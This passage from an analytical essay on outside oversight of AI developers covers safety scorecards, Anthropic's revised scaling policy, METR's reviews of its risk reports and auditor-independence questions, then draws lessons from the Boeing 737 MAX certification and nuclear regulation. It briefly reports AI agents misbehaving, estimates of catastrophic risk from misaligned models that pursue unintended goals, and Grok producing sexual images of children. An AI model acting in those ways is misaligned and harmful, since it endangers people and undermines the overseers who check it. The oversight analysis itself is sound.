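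Going by the published letter grades, removing the information-sharing domain from the AI Safety Index leaves the top four companies in the same order. But disclosure also affects the other domains, because reviewers can credit only the tests and policies they know about. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has difficulty distinguishing poor transparency from poor practice. The institute leaves out how much companies spend on protecting their models from theft, because they rarely publish this, so the quality of a company's security does not affect its grade.

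All three companies with an F overall failed to answer the questionnaire. Answering it is one of the ten information-sharing indicators, so the institute partly grades companies on their cooperation with it. Not answering also leaves reviewers with less evidence. Google DeepMind and Meta, for example, received some credit for whistleblowing arrangements that they described in the survey or published only in part. Some low grades also have other causes. xAI failed to answer for the first time since the first edition, but reviewers also cited reports that its Grok chatbot had produced sexual images of children on a large scale.

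Mistral told AFP that the index does not suit its open approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The objection is partly fair, because one indicator is whether a company stops customers from removing safeguards by further training, which is very hard once anyone can download the model. But Mistral could still publish a safety framework, as Meta did, even though Meta has also released open models.

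A company can decline to take part in Stanford's scorecard without its score falling much. Anthropic and Mistral both wrote reports for the 2024 edition. In 2025 both declined, and the researchers compiled the reports themselves. Anthropic's score fell 5 points and Mistral's fell 37. Companies that wrote their own reports scored higher on average, but they may have volunteered because they had more to disclose.

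Reliance on a developer's own account is harder to fix. The Future of Life Institute says that it cannot verify companies' claims and must assume that official reports are truthful. Outsiders sometimes correct the company's account. Meta's written whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that barred a former employee from criticising it. Without such a source, an error in a company's report carries over into its grade. For example, a scorecard based on Anthropic's August risk report would probably have repeated the understatement that METR later found in it.

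### Have scorecards changed what developers do?

The best evidence that scorecards influence developers concerns disclosure. For the 2024 edition, the Stanford team began asking companies to write reports for the index. Every company also scored in 2023 made new information public, covering 16.6 items on average. Some revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used to train their main models. The index clearly prompted these disclosures, because the companies made them in the reports they wrote for it.

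The case on security is similar but weaker. Of 16 companies that had promised the Biden administration to protect their models from theft, 11 had published nothing about it by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies described their protections, and Wan and colleagues say that the index led to some of these disclosures. The two groups of companies differ, so the figures do not measure the size of the effect.

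According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of companies that agreed to write a report when the team contacted them fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. The average score also fell, from 58 to 41, but this is a poor measure of conduct because the team had replaced or rewritten 91 of the 100 items and made several stricter.

Evidence that grades change how companies handle dangerous models is much thinner, and some of it suggests that they don't. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the July index mainly as a retreat, since Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic's overall grade stayed at C+, and it received the best grade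 for safety frameworks because its framework was still the most detailed. Abandoning one of its most important promises seems to have had little effect on Anthropic's grades because it still led a weak field.

Some companies did improve their frameworks over the same period. Meta, for example, published more detail on how it identifies risks, as the institute's reviewers had long wanted. But the institute noted that compliance deadlines in the United States and the European Union were approaching, and a legal deadline gives a company a stronger reason to rewrite its framework than the chance to raise its grade from D to D+.

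## Independent analysis of developers' safety frameworks and risk reports

An analyst who reads one framework closely looks at what the company has committed to do and whether it has done it, whereas scorecards mostly compare companies. Frameworks are public, so anyone can do much of this work. Anthropic's periodic risk reports, which explain how dangerous it thinks its models are and why, are harder to check because much of the evidence stays inside the company.

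### How an analyst takes a framework apart

The analyst first lists every sentence that commits the company to something. Much of a framework is explanation, and a phrase such as "we aim to" commits a company to very little. For each commitment, the analyst notes who must do what, by when, and what event triggers it.

The analyst then asks whether anyone could show that the company had broken its commitment. To take an invented example, a company that promises "appropriate safeguards for powerful models" can call whatever it does appropriate. If it instead promises not to release a model until an outside team has spent 30 days trying to get round the safeguards, a release on day 20 is a breach.

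Real commitments often fall between these two. According to PC Gamer, Anthropic's original policy was that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outstripped its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. To show a breach, an outsider would have needed to know that a model had reached the next level and that the safeguards for that level were not ready, and Anthropic's staff were best placed to know both.

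Comparing versions of a safety framework reveals deletions that a reader of the current text would miss. It also shows which rules applied on a given date, which matters because companies revise their frameworks often. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0.

The last step is to compare developers' commitments with their conduct. Since May 2025 Anthropic has deployed some models with classifiers, which are filters meant to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's August 2026 risk report disclosed that the filters had not covered contractors' chats until April 2026. Whether this broke a commitment depends on whether the policy's wording covered contractors as well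 as customers. Outsiders could ask this only because Anthropic had disclosed the lapse.

### What version 3 changed about pausing

Anthropic's earlier policy set capability levels and the safeguards each one required. Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, dropped that commitment. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the new version also turned some future safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. One was RAND Security Level 4, a demanding standard for protecting models from theft. Anthropic did not lower any safeguard it already had.

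Anthropic argued that some of the old commitments made sense only if other companies matched them. It thought that if it stopped alone, less careful companies might overtake it, which would be worse for safety. Semafor quoted a board member who did not want the company "tying [ourselves] to the mast", and an executive who had told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

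The new policy puts more weight on disclosure, in effect replacing Anthropic's promise to stop with promises to explain its decisions. It provides for a published safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside review of those reports. Anthropic (2026) said that it wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the main change is that Anthropic no longer commits to withholding a potentially unsafe model if another company has already released one. He reported that many people now expected Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but not enough to interfere much with its business. He asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic couldn't keep it.

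Anthropic's argument about competitors is a reasonable case for a conditional promise, but the sentence in its original policy contained no such condition. The new position is also harder to check, because an outsider would now have to judge whether a rival had released something comparably dangerous, and the rival would hold much of the evidence.

Anthropic's later conduct was better than its critics' worst expectations. In August 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI agents misbehaved, Anthropic reported that it had slowed some of its reinforcement learning to improve safety. But it could have continued at full speed without breaking a pause commitment.

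### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

Other developers' frameworks were also weak on pausing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a SaferAI study by Stelling and colleagues, scored 12 frameworks between 8% and 35% on criteria drawn partly from nuclear power, aviation and finance. Most companies had not stated the capability level at which they would pause development, had not put a number on the risk they would accept, and had no systematic way to look for risks they hadn't thought of.

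The criteria follow a model framework by Campos and colleagues. Campos founded SaferAI, so the organisation was grading companies against its own standard. A developer could fairly object to judging software like a reactor. The study's most useful figure avoids that objection. A company that adopted the best practices already present across the 12 frameworks would score 52%, so at least part of the shortfall involves steps that some AI company has already committed to taking.

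Checking whether companies keep their commitments is harder when they publish little. By the end of 2024, 11 companies had published nothing about their promise to protect their models from theft. They may have protected those models well or badly.

### METR and Anthropic's risk reports

The quality of Anthropic's reports matters more now that the company relies on reporting in situations where it once promised to pause. METR has twice reviewed the reports' section on automated research, which covers what could happen if AI took over much of the work of scientists and engineers.

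In the February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion in May but found the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey had too few respondents and answer options that were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people answer such questions poorly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

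METR said that, on the report's evidence alone, it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. METR published its original review alongside an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and told readers to rely on the original. Publishing both lets readers see what the developer's response changed.

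METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it. That possibility was central to the next dispute.

Anthropic's July policy has a threshold for such a speedup. As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises it, Anthropic meets the threshold when two things are true:

- Anthropic observes or expects its models' overall capabilities to be improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research.
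- The cause is plausibly AI's own contribution, and not growth in computing power or other inputs.

Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic plans to make its models harder to steal, and to monitor everything that happens inside its AI development, by the time it reaches that point. In the August report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached it.

In November METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed what it called the "early warning threshold". The two judgements are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low.

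Brinsa says the private version of the August report, which METR also saw, called a doubled pace plausible. If so, METR's conclusion was close to what Anthropic had written privately, and the public report gave readers a more reassuring answer instead of simply withholding the answer, as redaction normally does. Even a careful analyst who checked the public report against the policy would have concluded that Anthropic was further from the threshold than the company itself believed.

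Mowshowitz had welcomed the August report because Anthropic volunteered so much information, some of it alarming. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he called it a moderately positive update "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". METR's review is a reason to trust that presumption less, at least on the speed of research.

Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold depends partly on the baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its models improved by an average of 10 points a year before the speedup and now improve by 20, twice as fast. If the baseline is instead the fastest sustained stretch of the earlier period, and that was 13 points a year, they now improve only about 1.5 times as fast, and Anthropic is below the threshold. If AI was already helping by 2025 and the rate before that was 8, they now improve 2.5 times as fast. METR's separate estimate for October,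 roughly double but possibly 1.3 or 3 times, is consistent with either answer. The condition about the cause is easier to meet, because the policy requires only that AI's contribution be a plausible explanation.

Cotra concluded from METR's published findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Earlier that week, Anthropic had said in its filing for the stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The difference between "may" and "expects" matters because, if "expects" in the policy covers the near future, a company that expected to double its pace next month would already have met the threshold. McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who answered METR's findings, promised that the company's own analysis would cover where it stands against its policy.

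METR's reviews vary in thoroughness, so a reader can infer little from the mere fact that METR has reviewed a section. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined another part of the August report, where Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that pursue unintended goals) from very low to low. The three METR reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not ask for any redactions. The November review, by contrast, drew on 11 weeks of access to data and staff.

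### Can METR judge a kind of policy it helped to invent?

METR helped to create the kind of policy it now assesses. Chris Painter, now METR's president, said in his talk *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* that in early 2023 METR had formulated the original idea of what to ask of companies, with advice from Paul Christiano and others. Companies and other researchers then built on it. Anthropic published its first policy on 19 September 2023 and thanked METR's team, then part of the Alignment Research Center, for its help. A week later the team published a post explaining why it found such policies promising, according to METR's *Updates*. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.

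METR states on its website that it prototyped the approach and that many developers have adopted policies built on it. The site's short summary of METR's conflict-of-interest policy does not mention this role.

Accountants would call this a possible self-review threat. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, American law has barred a listed company's auditor from designing its financial information systems or keeping its books. The international code of ethics bars auditors of listed companies from providing any other service that might lead them to review their own work. It still allows advice that arises from the audit, provided the client's managers make the decisions.

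Under similar rules, METR could have advised Anthropic in May to survey more staff and offer more detailed answers, because that advice came from its review. Its help with the 2023 policy is closer to designing a client's system. But the American ban covers work done while the firm is the auditor, and METR first reviewed an Anthropic risk report two years later. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. An accounting regulator might therefore tolerate the arrangement, although nobody has had to rule on it because these rules do not apply to METR.

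METR's early role matters less when it assesses whether a survey supports a conclusion about risk. It gains little there by defending the policy, and its May review was severe. The role matters more when METR assesses whether policies based on capability thresholds work at all, because a negative answer would count against one of its best-known ideas. Version 3 made that question urgent, and answers from organisations that did not help to develop the approach deserve more weight.

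Anthropic's criteria for independence would not exclude METR for having helped to write the rules. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company said evaluators should not own its shares or depend on it financially or operationally.

Some critics think METR has larger conflicts of interest. Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR would probably have to recuse itself if accounting rules applied. Gyges quoted METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. The essay appeared in September, and METR's criticism of Anthropic in November counts in METR's favour but does not remove these ties.

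Gyges suggested that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly. This would cost far less than another assessment, and an outside firm could judge better than METR's staff what a reasonable outsider would think, which is METR's own test. The firm could examine METR's role in the 2023 policy, its staff's friendships and its shared office.

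## Aviation: letting manufacturers certify their own aircraft

American aviation law allows a kind of self-review that accounting rules forbid. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can authorise a manufacturer's employees to confirm that its aircraft meet federal safety rules, an arrangement known as delegated certification. The FAA relied on this arrangement when it approved the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

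### Who signs, and for whom

A new airliner design needs a type certificate, which confirms that it meets the rules. Each finished aircraft then needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it is safe to operate. A federal statute, 49 U.S.C. 44702(d), lets the FAA delegate to a qualified private person any matter related to issuing either certificate, including the required tests and inspections.

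The FAA lets large manufacturers certify their own aircraft through its Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme. The manufacturer sets up a unit, staffed by its own employees, that acts on the FAA's behalf. FAA rules prohibit the rest of the company from putting undue pressure on the unit's members.

At the time of the MAX, Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that oversaw it had 45, of whom 24 were engineers, with two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme. These figures come from *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team that the FAA set up after the second crash. A former head of the US accident investigation board led the team. Its members came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, and none of the FAA members had worked on certifying the MAX.

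In a design project, the FAA decides which rules apply, which plans and findings to judge itself, and which to leave to the company's unit. The FAA's small office at Boeing therefore had to judge what the FAA had kept and supervise everything it had delegated.

The main reason to delegate is expertise. According to the review team, most aviation authorities do it because it gives them a pool of specialists. Delegation also saves public money. To do the unit's work itself, the FAA would have needed roughly 33 new publicly funded staff for every person it had in that office, and many would have had to come from Boeing. The FAA also argues that its inspectors can do more good earlier in manufacturing than by signing certificates at the end.

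### What Boeing told the FAA about the software

In June 2012, Boeing applied to certify the MAX as a new version of the 737, which the FAA had first approved in 1967. For a new version, the rules require a fresh assessment only of the changes and whatever they affect. Boeing was under heavy financial pressure to compete with Airbus's A320neo and wanted to hold down costs and stay on schedule.

The MAX's larger engines made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the air.

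The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is the fullest account of what Boeing disclosed. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation that collected about 600,000 pages of records. They found that in June 2013 people at Boeing planned to describe MCAS as part of an existing function, which would avoid tougher certification requirements and more pilot training. An authorised representative, a Boeing employee who acts for the FAA, agreed with the plan. Boeing also did not classify MCAS as safety-critical, a label that would have attracted closer scrutiny.

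Boeing first designed its MCAS software for certain high-speed turns. It later extended MCAS to low speeds and made it much more aggressive, but the certification plans and the preliminary safety assessment did not describe the extension. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found the description of MCAS scattered across several documents, many of them revisions of papers for the previous 737. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard analysis, too late to influence the design, while important assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal papers. Boeing may have briefed some FAA staff in person, but the reviewers could not see what it had told them.

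One of those assumptions, found in federal guidance, is that a pilot will respond to this kind of malfunction within four seconds. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an MCAS activation, and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell the FAA, and the committee conceded that no rule required Boeing to do so. References to MCAS were also removed from the draft manual for flight crews, so the FAA board that set training requirements was not fully aware of the software.

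Meanwhile, the FAA let Boeing's unit accept about 40% of the project's certification plans at the start, and more as the project went on. It kept the safety documents related to MCAS for itself at first, but later delegated those too.

The reviewers believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. Nobody can test that, but it is a striking judgement from a team that included FAA employees. The reviewers also thought that some of the FAA's engineers at Boeing knew too little about key technical aspects of the MAX. This weakens the claim somewhat, since those engineers might have missed the problem even if they had read the documents.

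According to CAPA's *US DoT finds weaknesses in US FAA certification and delegation processes* (2021), a 2021 audit by the US Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that its limitations had led to a significant misunderstanding of MCAS. The problem therefore lay partly in the rules, which did not require Boeing to show the regulator the information it most needed.

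### Pressure on the people who signed

In 2016 an authorised representative at Boeing raised concerns inside the company about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data, which later brought the aircraft down. Colleagues dismissed the concerns or did not investigate them thoroughly. The representative did not take them to the FAA, so in DeAngelo's terms the assessor found the fault but did not report it.

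Boeing's procedures made it easy for problems to go unreported to the FAA. A representative with a problem had to try to solve it inside the unit first. Boeing's guidelines allowed representatives to contact the FAA directly only on technical matters, to understand a documented way of showing compliance, and they then had to give the unit a summary of the conversation. The Joint Authorities Technical Review also found signs of undue pressure on representatives, which it thought might come from conflicting priorities. The FAA had already made a formal finding on undue pressure, based on its own interviews with representatives, and required corrective action.

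A representative's salary and promotion depended on Boeing, so V in the condition for honest reporting was the value of the rest of their career. A representative who reported a concern that colleagues had already dismissed was putting a lot at risk.

The House Transportation Committee described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. It blamed "regulatory capture", even though Congress had removed the agency's duty to promote aviation in 1996. In a draft internal survey of the FAA's safety staff, 43% of respondents thought the agency delegated too much certification to industry, and 49% believed it would not address safety concerns. Unhappy employees may have been more likely to respond, but the proportions are large.

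### Two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, told the crew to cut power to the part of the tail that MCAS was moving, and they landed safely. The captain's maintenance log entry did not mention that they had cut the power. The next day a different crew flew the same aircraft without that information. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

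The FAA ordered airlines to add emergency instructions to the flight manual but let the MAX keep flying. On 10 March 2019 another faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off. All 157 people on board died. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

The committee recorded allegations of poor maintenance against both airlines. Poor maintenance may explain why a sensor failed, but not why a single failed sensor could bring down an airliner.

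### The 2020 act

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Several of its provisions directly address the failures on the MAX. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including information about systems that move the flight controls without pilot input. The FAA must approve each new member of a company's unit, and companies may not interfere with unit members' work. The agency may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will behave.

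No airliner passed under the full requirements for nearly six years. The first was the 737 MAX 10, which the FAA certified on 20 October 2026, according to CAPA's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10* (2026). The FAA required an improved angle-of-attack system, which Boeing also plans to introduce on the other MAX models.

Other findings from the period suggest that legislation would not be enough. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure. Those tests were part of recertifying the MAX after the crashes, when Boeing was under intense scrutiny. In the 2021 audit *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, the DOT Inspector General doubted that the FAA could reliably spot the next serious problem at Boeing's unit. The auditors also wrote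 that the unit's structure did not ensure that its staff were "adequately independent" of Boeing, as Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reported. The FAA accepted all 14 of their recommendations.

### The door plug

In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. The concern this time was how Boeing built its aircraft, which the act's new rules on design did little to address. Fortune (2024) reported that the FAA had begun an audit of the production line and said it would also examine the risks of delegating inspections to Boeing.

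Investigators found that workers in parts of Boeing's production, outside the ODA unit, could also inspect the quality of their own work. The FAA acknowledged to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024) that this appeared to be an inherent conflict of interest.

The Inspector General reported again in October 2024, finding that the FAA did not use data to decide where to focus its audits, according to AIN (2024), a trade publication. The agency had also become slower to resolve allegations of undue pressure that Boeing had passed on. When FAA managers moved to expand the unit's powers, they did not know that another part of the agency was investigating such allegations, and they nearly went ahead without that information (DOT OIG, 2024).

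### Giving the work back

The FAA never withdrew Boeing's whole authorisation. It took back one task, issuing airworthiness certificates for finished aircraft, and has now returned it.

| From | Who certifies each finished 737 MAX | Who certifies each finished 787 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 2019 grounding | Boeing's unit | Boeing's unit |
| 2019 | FAA | Boeing's unit |
| 2022 | FAA | FAA |
| 29 September 2025 | Boeing's unit and the FAA in alternate weeks, for some aircraft | Boeing's unit and the FAA in alternate weeks, for some aircraft |
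| 20 July 2026 | Boeing's unit | Boeing's unit |

The alternate weeks were a rough experiment. If Boeing's staff had been more lenient than the FAA's inspectors, they should have recorded fewer faults in their weeks. The FAA (2026) said that findings were comparable over eight months but gave no figures. Unlike the surprise rechecks in Gujarat, the comparison was known to Boeing's staff, so it cannot show how strict they will be now that it has ended.

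The FAA says it will continue to inspect assembly work and audit production. AP's *US certifying Boeing's largest 737 Max after years of delays* reports that the agency renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years in May 2025 and has since been raising the limit on how many aircraft the company may build. The FAA still has some control over production. Johnsson and Ostrower (2026), in *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*, reported that in late November 2026 Boeing needed to complete an FAA audit before it could deliver aircraft from a new 737 assembly line.

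The Inspector General is again examining the FAA's supervision of Boeing, and this time also of other manufacturers and suppliers, according to *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen*, an article on the German site airliners.de. The FAA returned the certification task before that audit could show whether its oversight had improved.

### The case for delegation

Defenders of delegation can point to a strong safety record. When the Joint Authorities Technical Review reported in 2019, airliners worldwide had averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years, and American airlines had lost one passenger in more than ten years. The team's chairman said the FAA's certification process had played a major role in this record, and the team held that extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays engaged.

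Flying has been very safe under delegation, but this does not establish that delegation made it safe, because pilot training, air traffic control and engines also affect how often aircraft crash. The safety record may also make the form of delegation used on the MAX look safer than it was. The reviewers had not made a full survey, but letting a company accept its own certification plans did not appear to be a widespread FAA practice. If that is right, much of the industry's safety record comes from a more limited form of delegation.

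The stronger argument for delegation is that the manufacturer's specialists know more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they would find 80% of serious faults and a regulator's less experienced staff only 30%. If the regulator acts on everything it finds, delegation still catches more faults as long as the company's specialists pass on more than 37.5% of theirs. On the MAX, Boeing's specialists found the fault, but it was not passed on to the regulator. Protecting the people who report faults may therefore matter more than reducing the number of tasks that a regulator delegates.

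Alongside delegation, aviation has other checks that don't depend on the manufacturer's goodwill. Federal rules require manufacturers to report certain failures and defects, which gives the FAA evidence from aircraft in service. But a report can omit a crucial detail, as the captain's log entry on the Lion Air aircraft did.

Accident investigators are separate from the people who certified the aircraft. The Indonesian and Ethiopian authorities investigated the two MAX crashes, and the FAA required the MAX 10 to address recommendations from the US National Transportation Safety Board. An authorised representative who approves a bad design is therefore far more likely to be exposed than Gujarat's auditors were. But this deterrent was not enough on the MAX, and investigators can only begin work after an accident.

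The FAA can also withdraw a delegated task, as it did in 2019 and 2022. The threat of withdrawal puts pressure on a manufacturer only to the extent that the agency can do the work itself. Inspectors could take over the final check on each aircraft, but an office with 24 engineers could not have taken over the design work of a unit of 1,500, and Boeing would have known that. Foreign regulators supplied some of the missing pressure in March 2019, when they grounded the MAX without waiting for the FAA.

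## Nuclear power: separating the regulator from the promoter

Until January 1975, one American agency had a conflict of interest because it was responsible both for getting nuclear reactors built and for judging whether they were safe. Congress split the agency in two, and an international treaty later made it a general rule to separate the two jobs. Japan did not fully separate them until after the Fukushima accident.

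### The Atomic Energy Commission's two jobs

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies and made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both encouraging the new industry and protecting the public from it. An early test of this dual role was Fermi 1, a reactor planned near Detroit. The AEC's safety advisers had concerns about the reactor, but the AEC withheld their report from its oversight committee in Congress and from the governor of Michigan, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025). The AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, attended the ground-breaking ceremony while his agency was still reviewing the licence application.

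The most damaging dispute was over emergency cooling. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, so if a large pipe breaks and the cooling water is lost, an emergency system has to flood the core before it melts. In 1967 an AEC task force concluded that a melted core might break through the containment building, the plant's last barrier. The safety of the large new plants therefore depended heavily on emergency cooling, which nobody had tested at scale.

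The AEC planned a test reactor for this purpose. But according to a history by its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the AEC diverted money from that project to its breeder reactor programme, which promised an almost unlimited supply of fuel. The AEC's regulatory staff and safety advisers complained.

In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran small preliminary tests on a simulated core nine inches long. About 90% of the emergency water flowed out through the break without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in size and design, so the result did not show that real systems would fail. But the AEC tried to keep the tests from the public and withheld information about them even from its oversight committee. Utilities were pressing the AEC to license plants faster, and the agency was seeking the president's support for the breeder reactor. It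 published interim safety criteria before its own task force had finished studying the problem.

In DeAngelo's terms, the AEC found a possible fault and did not report it, because reporting it would have hurt its work promoting nuclear power. No company had paid it to keep quiet, so refusing industry money would not have helped.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, called the interim criteria "operationally vague and meaningless". *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* records that the group's witness, Daniel Ford, told the AEC's hearings he had been surprised by how close staff at the government's own laboratories were to the group's position. The hearings took 135 days and led to small but important changes in the criteria.

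The NRC's history also defends the AEC's regulatory staff, who often imposed requirements against the industry's wishes. They were badly overstretched. Between 1965 and 1970 their number grew by about 50% and their caseload by about 600%, so the average caseload per person rose nearly fivefold.

### Splitting the agency

The AEC had already tried separating the two jobs internally. It made regulation a distinct part of the agency in 1961 and moved the regulatory staff to another site in 1963, according to a government history in the archive of ICAAD, an advocacy group. But the same commissioners still headed both sides, and critics compared the arrangement to a fox guarding a henhouse.

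Supporters of nuclear power also wanted a split. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, President Nixon asked Congress for a new agency that could concentrate on licensing plants, presumably to license them faster. The AEC asked for legal separation that year. A White House file on the bill, now in the Ford Library, described separation as "a reform long sought by many groups".

President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) describes how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation and a research agency, later part of the Department of Energy, took over development. Both opened on 19 January 1975. The NRC had the final word on safety, so officials responsible for development could no longer overrule safety regulators.

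In 1979, four years after the NRC took over regulation from the AEC, half the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, and operators who misread the problem sharply reduced the emergency cooling. The AEC and the NRC had both concentrated on large pipe breaks. Separating the regulator from the promoter had removed a reason to ignore known dangers, but regulators could still miss dangers that nobody had studied.

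Congress used a weaker version of the remedy in aviation. The 1958 law that created the FAA told it to both promote and regulate civil aviation. After a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida in May 1996, critics argued that the promotional duty compromised safety, and Congress removed the word "promoting" that October, according to Flying's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA’s Original ‘Dual Mandate’?* The law still tells the FAA to encourage the development of civil aeronautics. Congress moved no staff and created no new agency, and the FAA's later handling of the 737 MAX suggests that changing the wording was not enough.

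### The international rule and Fukushima

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty adopted in Vienna on 17 June 1994, made separation an international obligation. Article 8 requires each country to take appropriate steps to ensure "an effective separation" between its regulator's functions and those of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy (copy published by the IFRC, 2020). The regulator must also have adequate authority, competence, money and staff. The article does not require the two bodies to belong to different ministries.

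Japan had joined the convention in the 1990s, but its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. About 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

Japan's parliament set up an inquiry that interviewed 1,167 people. Its findings, in the National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012), amount to a detailed account of a regulator working for the companies it regulated:

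- NISA told operators that they did not need to plan for a long loss of all power, and then asked them to write the justification for ignoring it.
- NISA and the plant's owner, TEPCO, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the site could cut off all power. NISA issued no specific instructions.
- TEPCO had until June 2009 to check its reactors against new earthquake guidelines. It moved the deadline to January 2016 without asking, and had not reinforced the three oldest reactors when the earthquake struck.
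- NISA kept no records of its advice on tsunami defences and published none of it, so outsiders could not have discovered the problem.

NISA ignored several requests for the evidence about the power cuts, so the inquiry had to use its legal powers to obtain it. The inquiry blamed "regulatory capture", which it attributed partly to NISA's lack of expertise. Inspectors who understand less than the operator have to rely on the operator's explanation, whichever ministry employs them.

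In the English edition, the chairman called the accident a disaster "Made in Japan" and partly blamed obedience and insularity in Japanese culture. According to GEPR (2012), that phrase does not appear in the Japanese edition, which attributes the capture to politicians, officials and businessmen who shared a national goal. The Japanese edition's explanation is more useful to other countries, since any government can make an industry a national goal.

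The inquiry wanted a new regulator independent of the promoters, the operators and politics, with a strict "no-return rule" for staff. An official who expects to go back to the industry ministry has a career there to protect, just as an evaluator may hope for a job at a developer. The inquiry warned that renaming institutions would not solve the problem.

The Nuclear Regulation Authority, which opened in September 2012 under the environment ministry, is stronger than its predecessor, NISA. In November 2024 it refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. This was its first refusal under the new safety rules, and NISA seems unlikely to have done the same. But the old relationships with the industry ministry did not disappear. In February 2023 the authority approved new rules for running reactors beyond 60 years by four votes to one,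 after its staff had discussed the change with the ministry in meetings they had not made public.

### Inspectors who live with the plant

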